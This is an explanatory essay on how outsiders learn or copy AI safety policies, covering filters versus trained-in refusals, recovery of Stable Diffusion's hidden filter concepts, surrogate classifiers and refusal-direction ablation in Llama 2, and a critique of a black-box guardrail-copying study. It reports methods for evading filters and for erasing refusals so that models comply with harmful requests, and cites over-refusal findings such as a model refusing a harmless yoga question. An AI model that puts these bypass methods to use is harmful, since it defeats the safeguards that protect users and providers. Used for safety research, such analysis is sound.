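# Do separate filters or trained-in values reveal more of an AI system's safety policy?

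## What a safety policy is and how outsiders can learn it

An AI system's safety policy is the set of rules that determine which requests the system answers, refuses or answers only in part. Companies enforce this policy in two main ways. They can add a separate classifier, called a filter or guardrail, that reads the user's request or the model's reply and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category. Or they can train the model itself to refuse. Many providers, including Microsoft and Anthropic, do both.

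Even a company that publishes its rules cannot publish every decision that follows from them. So users, researchers, rivals and people who want something forbidden learn about the policy mostly by sending requests and examining the responses. How much they learn depends on which part of the system refused and what the system returns with the refusal.

### One request and three places to stop it

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks an AI assistant for glass tubes that measure toxic gas in a workshop. The request is harmless, but it contains words that also appear in dangerous requests, and any of three safeguards might stop it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists what the clerk's software would receive on Azure OpenAI, a service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models.

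If the input filter blocks the prompt, the software gets an HTTP 400 error instead of an answer. According to Microsoft, the error also includes the risk category that triggered the filter.

If the prompt gets through the filter, the answering model may still refuse. A trained-in refusal is a polite sentence or two of ordinary text, with the same success code and end marker as a useful answer. The clerk can recognize it at once, but the software can detect it only if someone has programmed it to check the wording.

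If the model does answer, an output filter checks the answer. If the filter classes any of it as harmful, the software usually receives no text and a finish reason of "content_filter". But many applications show text while the model is still writing, so the user sees a partial answer that suddenly stops. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a similar cut-off for Claude 4 and later models, and *Refusals and fallback*, its instructions for developers, recommends discarding the fragment. Anyone who has already seen the fragment can tell that the refusal came from outside the answering model, because that model was in the middle of complying.

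Anthropic's signals distinguish filter from model less clearly than Microsoft's do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifier blocks and model refusals shared one stop reason, "refusal". A second field named the classifier that had acted, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explained in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. That field can be empty, which leaves the developer with only a generic refusal.

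A developer that builds a chatbot on either service receives the codes, but it can hide all of these signals from its users by showing the same apology for each one.

### Rule text, decision boundary, system layout

The clerk's refusal could give away three different things, and they do not come as a package.

Rule text is the written policy. Some companies publish theirs. Anthropic, for example, has published the constitution it uses to train Claude. Microsoft also publishes definitions of four severity levels, from safe to high, for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with an example for each.

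The decision boundary is the line between the requests a system allows and the requests it refuses. A filter's boundary can be defined exactly. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical commercial filter as a risk score S(y) for a text y and a threshold τ. The filter passes y if S(y) ≤ τ and blocks it otherwise, so the boundary lies where the score equals τ. Lowering τ blocks more harmful texts but also more harmless ones, and blocking harmless texts is called over-refusal. (The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, but this part of the paper only defines terms.) A model with trained-in refusals also has a boundary, but no engineer set it as a number, and chance can shift it from one reply to the next.

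An outsider cannot tell from the text of a rule exactly which requests a system will block. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Its published definition of violence is the same for requests in English and Finnish, but the filter may well block a request in one language and allow the same request in the other.

System layout means which safeguards exist, in what order they run, and which one acted on a given request. The error codes above reveal parts of this layout. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the response includes an error message to that effect. That message reveals a fair amount about the layout but nothing about the rules. Anthropic can pass a refused request to a second model, and its response then names the model that answered.

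### How much one reply can reveal

Information theory puts a ceiling on what an outsider can get from each reply. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a system refuses a share p of the requests that someone sends, and returns either an answer or a bare refusal, each reply carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

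If a request has a probability of refusal of p = 0.5, the outcome gives the sender 1 bit of information. At p = 0.01 it gives only 0.08 bits, because the sender could have predicted "answered" every time and been right in 99 cases out of 100. Outsiders therefore learn very little from ordinary requests. They learn more from requests whose outcome is hard to predict, which lie near the boundary between what the system answers and what it refuses.

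Unreliable replies carry less information. Suppose a yes/no reply matches the true rule only 60% of the time, and the sender initially considers both answers equally likely. The sender starts with one bit of uncertainty. The reply reduces this to H(0.6) = 0.97 bits, so it supplies about 0.03 bits. About 34 such replies carry as much information as one reliable reply.

An outsider learns more per request when the system gives reasons for its refusals. If a refusal names one of eight equally likely reasons, the reason carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. By late 2026 Anthropic's category field had five possible values, such as cyber harm and biological harm, and could also be empty. These six outcomes carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, in addition to the information from the refusal itself. An outsider who is refused on half of all requests could therefore learn up to 2.3 bits per request on average, compared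 with 1 bit if the system gave no reasons. Microsoft's severity labels could carry up to 8 bits, because four categories with four levels each allow 256 combinations. The actual amount is lower, since most texts are "safe" in most categories.

A filter that always returns the same verdict on the same text gives one noise-free bit of information for each well-chosen request, and repeating the request reveals nothing more. Its mistakes are also repeatable, so someone who finds a harmful request that the filter passes can rely on it passing again until the company changes the filter.

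Models are less consistent, though more consistent than the 60% example might suggest. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports tests of four open models on 876 harmful prompts. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Each model received each prompt 20 times, under five random seeds and four settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest. If we simplify by assuming only two possible verdicts and equal error rates for both, those figures correspond to about 0.9 and 0.5 bits per reply. Some of the variation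 comes from the labelling, since two different judge models agreed on only 89% of the replies that both had labelled.

Instability varied by topic. By Larsen's measure, a prompt is unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies fall under one label. Of the 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Replies vary most where the rule itself is unclear. This makes a single reply less informative, but an outsider can learn more by repeating the request. If a model refuses a request 11 times in 20, the request is probably close to the line between what the policy allows and what it forbids. A filter that returns only a flat refusal doesn't show how close a request is to that line.

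Repeating a question helps an outsider only when the model's errors are independent. If each reply has a 60% chance of being right, the outsider would need to ask about 65 times and take the majority answer to be right 95% of the time. If the model departs from its maker's written rule in the same way every time, asking again just confirms the departure. The outsider then knows where the model's decision boundary is but is wrong about what the written rule says.

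The same caution applies to the reasons given for a refusal. A filter's category code is short, but it identifies which classifier acted. A model's refusal may be a paragraph long and can hold far more than 3 bits of information, but the reason it gives may not be the one in the policy. A longer reply therefore reveals more about the policy only to the extent that its content is true.

### Replies, scores, weights

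So far the outsider has had little more than black-box access, which means being able only to send requests and see replies. Two further levels of access matter.

At the next level, filter scores are visible. Azure customers can see the severity labels and choose the severity at which the filter starts to block in each category. Customers approved by Microsoft can also switch a filter to "annotate only", which returns the labels and blocks nothing. Customers can therefore see roughly how far each text is from the boundary, instead of having to infer the boundary from refusals.

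Open-weight access gives outsiders the most to study. Anyone can download the model's parameters, examine its internal workings, and test the policy's boundary as often as their hardware allows, without the provider watching. The parameters are a very large table of numbers, so outsiders still cannot simply read the rules from them. A company can release its answering model this way and keep its filter on its own servers, or release both.

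Older research measured how much more outsiders can learn from a model's scores than from its replies alone. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried to copy models on Amazon and BigML, two services that let customers train a model and query it over the internet. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. Both services returned a precise confidence score with each prediction, so the simplest models could be copied by solving equations. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each score gives one equation in those unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to find them all. On Amazon, the researchers copied a digit recogniser with 650 queries, which cost seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. Copying decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013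 queries.

Tramèr and the others then tested the obvious defence of returning the label but hiding the score. For several kinds of model, they could still make copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. A gap of that size is unsurprising, because a score with ten decimal places can carry up to 33 bits and a yes/no label at most one.

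These were small models with a fixed list of inputs. A language model accepts any text, and nobody can find its whole decision boundary by solving a few equations. An outsider can instead build a surrogate, which imitates the safeguard based on its observed decisions, but it is reliable only for the kinds of requests its builder has tried.

### Getting past a rule without knowing it

Learning a system's safety policy is different from jailbreaking the system, which means finding an input that gets it to give what the policy forbids. How much an outsider knows about the policy is a poor guide to how easy a jailbreak is to find. Everyone knows that a cash machine asks for a PIN, but that knowledge doesn't let anyone withdraw money. A company can likewise publish its rule in full and enforce it with a filter that rarely errs. If a company keeps its rule secret but its filter is poorly made,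 someone may get past the filter without ever learning the rule.

Lowd and Meek (2005) formalized the second case in *Adversarial Learning*, using spam as the example. Their spammer can send any message to a test account and see whether the filter blocks it. The spammer wants a message that gets through and stays as close as possible to the original sales pitch, not a copy of the filter. For filters that add up a weight for each word present, Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word matters to the filter at all is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But they also proved that the spammer can get a message past such a filter with at most twice the minimum number of changed words, using a number of queries that stays manageable as the vocabulary grows.

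They then simulated the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which used almost 290,000 features to classify messages. The median attack took 9,000 to 261,000 queries and changed 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use. More than half the time, the number of changes was within 17% of the minimum possible. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search never started.

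Each reply reveals at most one bit, so even 261,000 yes/no answers carry fewer bits than the filter had features. The spammer therefore cannot have learned the whole filter. The unlearned part was the largest, but it would have been almost no help for evasion, since perfect knowledge would have spared a typical spammer only a handful of words.

Leaks can still do harm. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker can use a copied model to work out what the original will miss. An attacker with a good copy can do this out of the provider's sight and free of charge, whereas one without a copy must make every attempt through an account that the provider can limit, bill or close. Anthropic charges for some refusals, in the categories where it measures few false positives, expressly to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. Providers can also look for suspicious patterns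 across many requests or accounts, known as batch-level monitoring, which would probably detect the tens of thousands of near-identical messages in the spam experiment.

Whether a company should keep its safeguards secret resembles a question that cryptographers settled long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German, wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures its design. Only the key has to stay secret, because a key is small and easy to replace. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

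Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to AI safeguards. It implies that a safeguard shouldn't depend on hiding its rules or system layout, and Anthropic has in fact described the design of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. Publishing the design of a sound cipher doesn't weaken it, because guessing the key remains hopeless. But a classifier has no key, and its mistakes are fixed in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can search for those mistakes at leisure. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps the defender, if only by delaying attackers. Kerckhoffs's reasoning still suggests putting any unavoidable secret in the part that is easiest to change. A company can replace a separate filter without touching the answering model. To change a trained-in refusal, it has to train the model again, and if the weights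 are already public, the old version stays in circulation.

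## When the files are public: Stable Diffusion's image filter and the refusals inside Llama 2

Stability AI released the files of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, together with a separate filter for explicit images. Meta released the parameters of its Llama 2 chat models, which had been trained to refuse some requests, in July 2023. Outsiders had the files of both safeguards, so the two can be compared on equal terms. Researchers recovered a list of forbidden concepts from the filter, but what they extracted from Llama 2 predicts refusals without containing any rules.

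### The filter's 17 concepts

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Its filter checks each picture and replaces it with a black one if it seems explicit. The developers added the filter only three days before the public release. They published its code but no documentation, and they stored the forbidden concepts only as vectors (long lists of numbers).

The vectors come from CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both pictures and text into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the vector for "horse" lies fairly close to those of horse photographs. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how the filter uses them. CLIP first converts the finished picture into a vector v of 768 numbers. The filter then compares v with 17 stored vectors,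 each made from a forbidden word or phrase. For each stored vector c it calculates the cosine similarity,

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖),

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the filter blocks the picture if any of the 17 similarities exceeds its threshold. The thresholds look low because CLIP's picture vectors and text vectors rarely line up closely, even when the caption fits.

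Three more vectors stand for what the code calls "special care" concepts. If an image comes close enough to one of these, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, so it blocks more pictures.

Outsiders could use the code and the vectors to calculate how far any picture lay from each threshold, so they already had the exact decision boundary. They also had the system layout, but they didn't have the rule text, meaning the words the vectors were made from.

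Rando and the others recovered the words by guessing. They ran CLIP's text encoder over the 10,000 most common English words and several shorter lists, including profanities and body parts, and looked for words whose vectors matched a stored one with a similarity of 1, which confirms the guess. When a concept was a phrase, the closest single words usually suggested what it was. One pass over the lists took about a minute on a graphics card that rents for less than a dollar.

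This works for the same reason that guessing weak passwords works. A word drawn at random from a list of 10,000 carries only log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13 bits of information, even when it is encoded as a vector of 768 numbers, so a computer can try every word on the list.

The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. They also recovered two of the three special care concepts exactly, and all three referred to children. After the paper came out, the researchers learned of a plain list of the concepts in an obscure repository of LAION, an organization that compiles image datasets. The list confirmed their 15 matches and supplied the missing phrases. One of their guesses, "naked person", had a similarity of 0.93 but missed an important part of the rule, because the real phrase referred to a child.

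LAION's list was also an imperfect guide, because it had five special care concepts while the filter used three. Anyone who wanted to know which rule was in force had to look at the filter's own files.

### What the list settled, and what it didn't

Rando and colleagues had already found by testing the filter that violent pictures got through, including ones of children. Tests alone can't distinguish a missing rule from one that works badly, but the recovered list showed that the filter had no concept for violence or gore, so the rule was missing.

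The list was much less useful for predicting the filter's mistakes. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although the pictures weren't explicit. When they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", the filter blocked none. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (short for "not safe for work"). Nobody would guess this from the 17 concepts, but the researchers could trace it because the files let them calculate which threshold each blocked picture had exceeded, which a user who saw only a black square could not do.

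The researchers got sexual pictures past the filter without using the list of recovered concepts, and one of their prompts succeeded about half the time. People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can also leave the filter out.

Hiding the concepts therefore added little security. The developers had a different purpose, and told the researchers that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues accepted this reason as valid but thought that the disadvantages of secrecy outweighed it. People who built apps on Stable Diffusion could not know that the filter ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a second filter for it.

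### Extracting a classifier from Llama 2

Llama 2 comes with no file of forbidden concepts. The same parameters produce its refusals and its other answers. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Targeting Alignment* that safety training nevertheless creates a classifier inside such a model. On this view, one part of the network sorts requests into those to refuse and those to answer, and the rest writes the reply. An outsider with the weights should then be able to extract an approximation of that part, which would be a surrogate in the sense used earlier.

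They first checked whether refused and answered prompts separate inside the network at all. A language model passes each prompt through a stack of layers, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that they used, and every layer produces a new vector. The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, measures how well two groups of such vectors separate. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance from the prompts in the other group. The prompt's score is

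s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for the layer is the average over all prompts. If a refused prompt lies 2 units on average from other refused prompts and 5 units from answered ones, its score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. A score near 1 means two tight, distant groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.5 indicates reasonable separation and anything below 0.25 indicates none worth speaking of. Comparing the score from layer to layer also gives a first idea of how deep in the network the classifier ends.

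A high score shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it, so the researchers then built surrogates and tested their predictions.

They used two sets of prompts. The first combined AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions with 520 harmless ones that they added in the same form. For example, they turned a request for a script that exploits software flaws into a request for one that finds and helps fix them. The second contained 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke over-refusal. The silhouette scores were consistently lower on OR-Bench, as expected, since its prompts were chosen to be hard to tell apart.

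To build a surrogate, the researchers sent every prompt to the full model at temperature zero and recorded whether it refused. Then they kept only the first part of the network, say the first 6 of Llama 2's 32 layers, and took the vector h that came out of it. On top they trained a classification head, a very small classifier that computes

σ(A·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The result is a number between 0 and 1, and the surrogate predicts a refusal if it exceeds a threshold. For Llama 2, the head has 4,096 weights and one constant, and training it takes less than a minute. The layers below it keep Meta's original weights.

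The head learns from the model's actual responses, including any mistakes. If Llama 2 refuses a harmless question, a good surrogate must predict that refusal too.

The researchers scored the surrogates by F1, which combines missed refusals and false alarms in one figure:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)).

TP is the number of refusals the surrogate predicts correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of refusals it misses. A surrogate that catches 80 of 100 refusals and raises 20 false alarms scores 80%. The tests covered Llama 2, Qwen 2.5, Gemma and Granite 3.1, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on both sets of prompts. In every case the surrogate scored above 80% with as little as 20% of the model. Scores were about 5% lower on OR-Bench than on AdvBench.

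The 20% figure holds for new prompts from the collection the surrogate was trained on. Surrogates trained on one collection and tested on the other needed more of the network. Gemma's surrogate reached 90% with a fifth of the model when tested on the same collection, and with about half when tested on the other. The small surrogates had probably learned to rely partly on the format of the prompts, since AdvBench contains only instructions and OR-Bench also contains questions. Surrogates with less than half the model were also unreliable on prompts written to deceive the model. About half the network is therefore the better estimate of what a faithful copy requires.

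Three further models gave weaker results, each for a different reason. Llama 3.1's refusals were harder to detect automatically because it words them differently from Llama 2. The makers of the Mistral model had described it as having no moderation mechanism. The third model was a version of Zephyr from which researchers had removed dangerous knowledge. It may respond to a harmful request with harmless text, so there is no refusal to predict. A surrogate that outputs only "refuse" or "answer" also cannot represent a policy of answering in part.

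Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also found that inputs designed to fool a surrogate often fooled the full model. Their method requires the model's weights, but other researchers have trained surrogates using only a model's replies.

### The refusal direction

Half a year earlier, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had proposed an even simpler account. They recorded the vectors inside a model for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

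r = (mean vector for harmful instructions) − (mean vector for harmless instructions).

They did this at every layer and at several positions in the prompt, and kept the difference with the strongest effect on refusals as the "refusal direction". They found one in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, including three sizes of Llama 2. Erasing this one direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

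When the researchers added the direction, for example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The added direction caused the refusal, not the danger the model cited. An outsider who saw only the reply might have inferred a rule that doesn't exist.

Erasing the direction permanently requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers. After this change, Llama 2 7B complied with 23% of 159 harmful requests when it had its default system prompt (the written instructions that precede the user's message) and 80% when it didn't. Qwen 7B complied with 79% with its system prompt and 75% without it. The system prompt partly protected Llama 2, but anyone who has the files can leave it out.

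Like each of Stable Diffusion's stored vectors, the refusal direction is a list of numbers that can be compared with a new input. Each stored vector started as a word or phrase, so Rando and colleagues could guess a word, convert it with CLIP and check for an exact match. But the researchers who computed the refusal direction averaged over instructions they had chosen, so there is no hidden phrase to guess.

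### More than one direction

Research since 2024 has confirmed that small internal changes can switch refusals on and off, but it has cast doubt on the idea that a single direction controls them. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that affect refusal independently of one another. They also found cones, or ranges of directions that all control refusal.

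Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished refusing a request from classifying it as harmful. They found a harmfulness direction at the last word fragment of the user's instruction and a refusal direction slightly later, at the markers that chat software adds after the instruction. To check that the two differ, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that a model may refuse a request that it internally classifies as harmless, so an outsider who could read the harm signal perfectly would still not know exactly which requests the model refuses.

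They also found that harmfulness directions vary by risk category. If refusals depended on a separate direction for each forbidden subject, the weights would contain something like Stable Diffusion's list after all. Two papers from 2026 address this possibility.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech and crime to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but adding almost any of them had nearly the same effect: the three models tested began to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals, with one direction producing moral judgements and another expressions of confusion. The choice mattered more when erasing directions. In Gemma 2, erasing the direction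 for any one kind undid at most 14% of the refusals of harmful prompts, while erasing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together undid 81%. Joad and colleagues concluded that refusals share a common core, to which each kind adds its own features.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, examined those additions more closely. For each of 11 risk categories, they computed a harm direction and subtracted the part common to all categories. In all three models they tested, the remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence most strongly tended to make harmless requests look harmful. The effect on refusals was less consistent. In Qwen 2.5, the remainder for hate raised the share of requests the model classified as harmful by 61 percentage points but caused refusals in 1% of cases. The remainder for illegal activity raised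 that share by 5 points and caused refusals in 7% of cases.

So the weights do hold information about categories. But Park and colleagues took their 11 categories from a published taxonomy and supplied the example prompts themselves, so their method can measure how a model treats a category somebody has named but can't list the categories the model's developer had in mind.

### Where the decision forms

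*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares safety refusals with refusals made because a model doesn't know the answer. The two kinds share a large common direction, which is most similar in the early to middle layers. Features specific to each kind emerge mainly in later layers. The researchers describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds afterwards. If that is right, it would help explain refusals like the one about yoga.

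The middle of the network also mattered in other studies. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into otherwise matching models without that training. They tested two pairs of models, mostly on sets of only 30 prompts. Copying the feed-forward weights, which process each position in the text separately, restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights, which combine information across positions. Layers 8 to 11, roughly a third of the way through, contributed most in both pairs. That fits fairly well with the finding that the first half of a network is enough to predict refusals.

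Two other papers place refusal in later layers. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in its late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal in its late ones. These results needn't conflict with those of Zong and colleagues, who studied which weights transfer refusals, not where the refusal signal is largest. The multilingual model's harm signal was shared across languages, but it refused unevenly between them, so an outsider reading that signal would not learn which languages the policy protects well.

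These findings don't seem limited to transformers, the design behind most language models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers, contains the same refusal representation as a transformer once one model's vectors are rotated to fit the other's.

A model's general sense of right and wrong may not reveal its refusal policy. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this on OLMo-3, whose developer published checkpoints from throughout training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining, the first stage of training, on a large body of text. The refusal direction arose afterwards and had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with its nearest forerunner. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests, refusals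 responded to a narrow harm signal, while the model's moral judgements drew on much broader content.

OLMo-3's answers about what is morally wrong are thus a poor guide to what it refuses. This result may not hold for every model. In less direct tests, Llama 3.1's refusals seemed to draw on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen 2.5 was unclear. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, refused on the basis of harm, but its written reasoning could lead it either to refuse or to comply.

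### A list or a predictor

The two recoveries differ most in what they reveal about subjects that nobody thought to test. The list of 17 concepts shows that Stable Diffusion's filter has no rule on violence. A surrogate of Llama 2 makes a prediction for any prompt, but its builder can check predictions only on prompts that somebody has written. If a company had trained a model to refuse questions about a competitor's products, neither a surrogate built from AdvBench and OR-Bench nor a refusal direction computed from ordinary harmful requests would give anyone a reason to look for that rule.

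An outsider who has Llama 2's weights can also put any question to Llama 2 itself. The surrogate takes less compute to run, and it mainly adds a score between 0 and 1 that shows roughly how close a prompt is to the boundary between answering and refusing. The score doesn't explain why Llama 2 refused, whereas the researchers could name the concept that made Stable Diffusion's filter block the pictures of Trump in a swimsuit.

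Some of this contrast comes from how Stability AI's filter stored its rules and would not apply to every separate filter. Its developers made each vector by running a short phrase through a public encoder, so outsiders could recover the phrases by guessing. If the developers had trained a classifier on thousands of labelled pictures instead, the file would have held no phrases to recover. Many later filters are trained classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 2, which is itself a language model. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that their method could extract a surrogate from such a filter too. Outsiders could then predict what the filter would block, but they would still need another source for the written rules.

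## Copying the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen from outside

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's weights, so outsiders can only send requests and read the replies. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to copy the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only that access. It reports a rule matching rate above 92% for less than $85 in fees. Its measurements support a much weaker claim, and they can't show whether the copied behaviour came from filters or trained-in refusals.

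### An 8-billion-parameter imitator

Each surrogate started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse some requests. Yao and colleagues trained and tested it on two collections of prompts. One had 3,600 jailbreak prompts for training and 400 for testing. The other covered prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a system's instructions, with 4,200 for training and 800 for testing.

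They tried two kinds of training. In supervised training, the surrogate learned to reproduce the commercial system's safe replies. In reinforcement learning, the surrogate wrote its own replies, the commercial system graded them from 0 to 6, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. Reinforcement learning mostly worked better, so the figures below are for it.

Other models then scored how harmful the replies were. The table gives the scores from Meta's open filter Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lower scores mean less harmful replies.

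| Test prompts and judge | ChatGPT: original / copy | DeepSeek: original / copy | Qwen3: original / copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, Llama Guard | 0.025 / 0.201 | 0.114 / 0.277 | 0.054 / 0.294 |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4o | 0.170 / 0.375 | 0.450 / 0.480 | 0.390 / 0.520 |
| Injection, Llama Guard | 0.164 / 0.219 | 0.151 / 0.239 | 0.213 / 0.253 |
| Injection, GPT-4o | 0.528 / 0.470 | 0.490 / 0.473 | 0.570 / 0.560 |

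On the jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard gave the copy of ChatGPT a score eight times as high as ChatGPT's own. The gaps for DeepSeek and Qwen3 were similar. For Qwen3, a simpler copying method that the researchers ran for comparison scored 0.287, slightly better than their own method.

On the injection prompts, GPT-4o rated all three copies as safer than the originals, but an accurate copy should score the same as the original, mistakes included. A model that refused everything would score close to zero, which counts as safe, yet nobody could learn anything about ChatGPT from it. The natural test of a copy is how often it makes the same decision as the original on the same prompt, and Yao and colleagues don't report this.

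The copies told harmful prompts from harmless ones with a reported accuracy of 84% to 90%. For the copy of ChatGPT on the jailbreak collection, the published rates are consistent with a test of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, in which the copy caught 170 of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10 of the harmless ones. But the copy was apparently scored against the collection's labels, not ChatGPT's decisions, so a good filter could do as well without imitating ChatGPT.

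The researchers also give no scores for Llama 3.1 before training. That version already refuses many harmful requests, so nobody can tell how much of the copy's behaviour came from ChatGPT and how much from Meta.

### What "rule matching" measured

The 92% comes from a multiple-choice quiz about values that covers nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. The copies trained on jailbreak prompts had F1 scores on the quiz ranging from 0.93 for DeepSeek to 0.95 for ChatGPT. Yao and colleagues did not compare the copies with any rules written by OpenAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

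Chat models probably agree on most such questions without any copying. If Llama already gave ChatGPT's answer to 90 questions in 100 before the imitation training, a score of 93% would mean that imitation had added three percentage points. Agreement on values may also be weak evidence of agreement on refusals. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's moral judgements poorly predicted what it refused.

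The researchers' measure of learning progress has a different problem. They define it as

LP = (T_original − T_start) / (T_copy − T_start),

where T is a toxicity score and T_start is the score of the surrogate before training. Suppose the surrogate starts at 0.6 and the original system scores 0.2. When training has brought the copy down to 0.5, the formula gives (−0.4)/(−0.1) = 4. At 0.3 it gives 1.33, and at 0.2, where the copy equals the original, it gives 1. The number therefore falls towards 1 as the copy improves.

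Yao and colleagues report the opposite. For ChatGPT on the injection prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, LP rose from 0.73 after 120 training steps to 1.0 after 600. With the sample numbers above, an LP of 0.73 would mean that the copy had a toxicity score of 0.05, making it much safer than the original, and that further training then made the copy more toxic. The fraction is probably upside down. Inverted, it gives 0.25 for a copy with a toxicity score of 0.5, 0.75 for a copy at 0.3 and 1 for a perfect match.

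Even the corrected formula doesn't fit the table. The copy scores 0.470 there and ChatGPT scores 0.528, so progress can't be exactly 1, whatever the starting score. The researchers may have capped the value at 1 or used a different training run. A value of 1 means only that the two average scores are equal. Two models could each give harmful answers to 20 of the same 100 prompts and still disagree on 40, if no prompt got a harmful answer from both.

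### Whose refusals did they copy?

Yao and colleagues describe a system in which a language model drafts a reply and a guardrail then corrects it, and they present their surrogate as a copy of the guardrail. But they trained it on the behaviour of whole systems, in which the answering model may also refuse, so the surrogate could not learn whether the model or the guardrail had refused.

Reinforcement learning made this worse. A filter can pass or block a text but can't follow instructions to mark an essay out of 6, so the grades must have come from the answering model, which applied a marking scheme that Yao and colleagues had written. Half of the marks depended on how closely a reply resembled the one the system would give. The other half depended on the researchers' list of harmful subjects and their idea of a good refusal. Any refusal phrase in reply to a harmful prompt earned at least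 3 points. The copies therefore learned partly from the researchers' views on safety, which may help explain why some were safer than the originals.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that the filter's share of a system's refusals ranged from 0% to 99% across tests on systems they ran themselves. They put WildGuard, an open-weight text filter, in front of two open models and sent 100 disguised harmful requests in each test. The filter blocked 28 to 30 of them and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the filter produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the harmful content was in a part of the input that WildGuard doesn't read, the filter blocked nothing and every refusal came from the model. The filter's share rose to 99% when the researchers gave it the plain request behind the disguise. No filter in real use receives the plain request, but some published test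 software makes it easy to supply it by accident.

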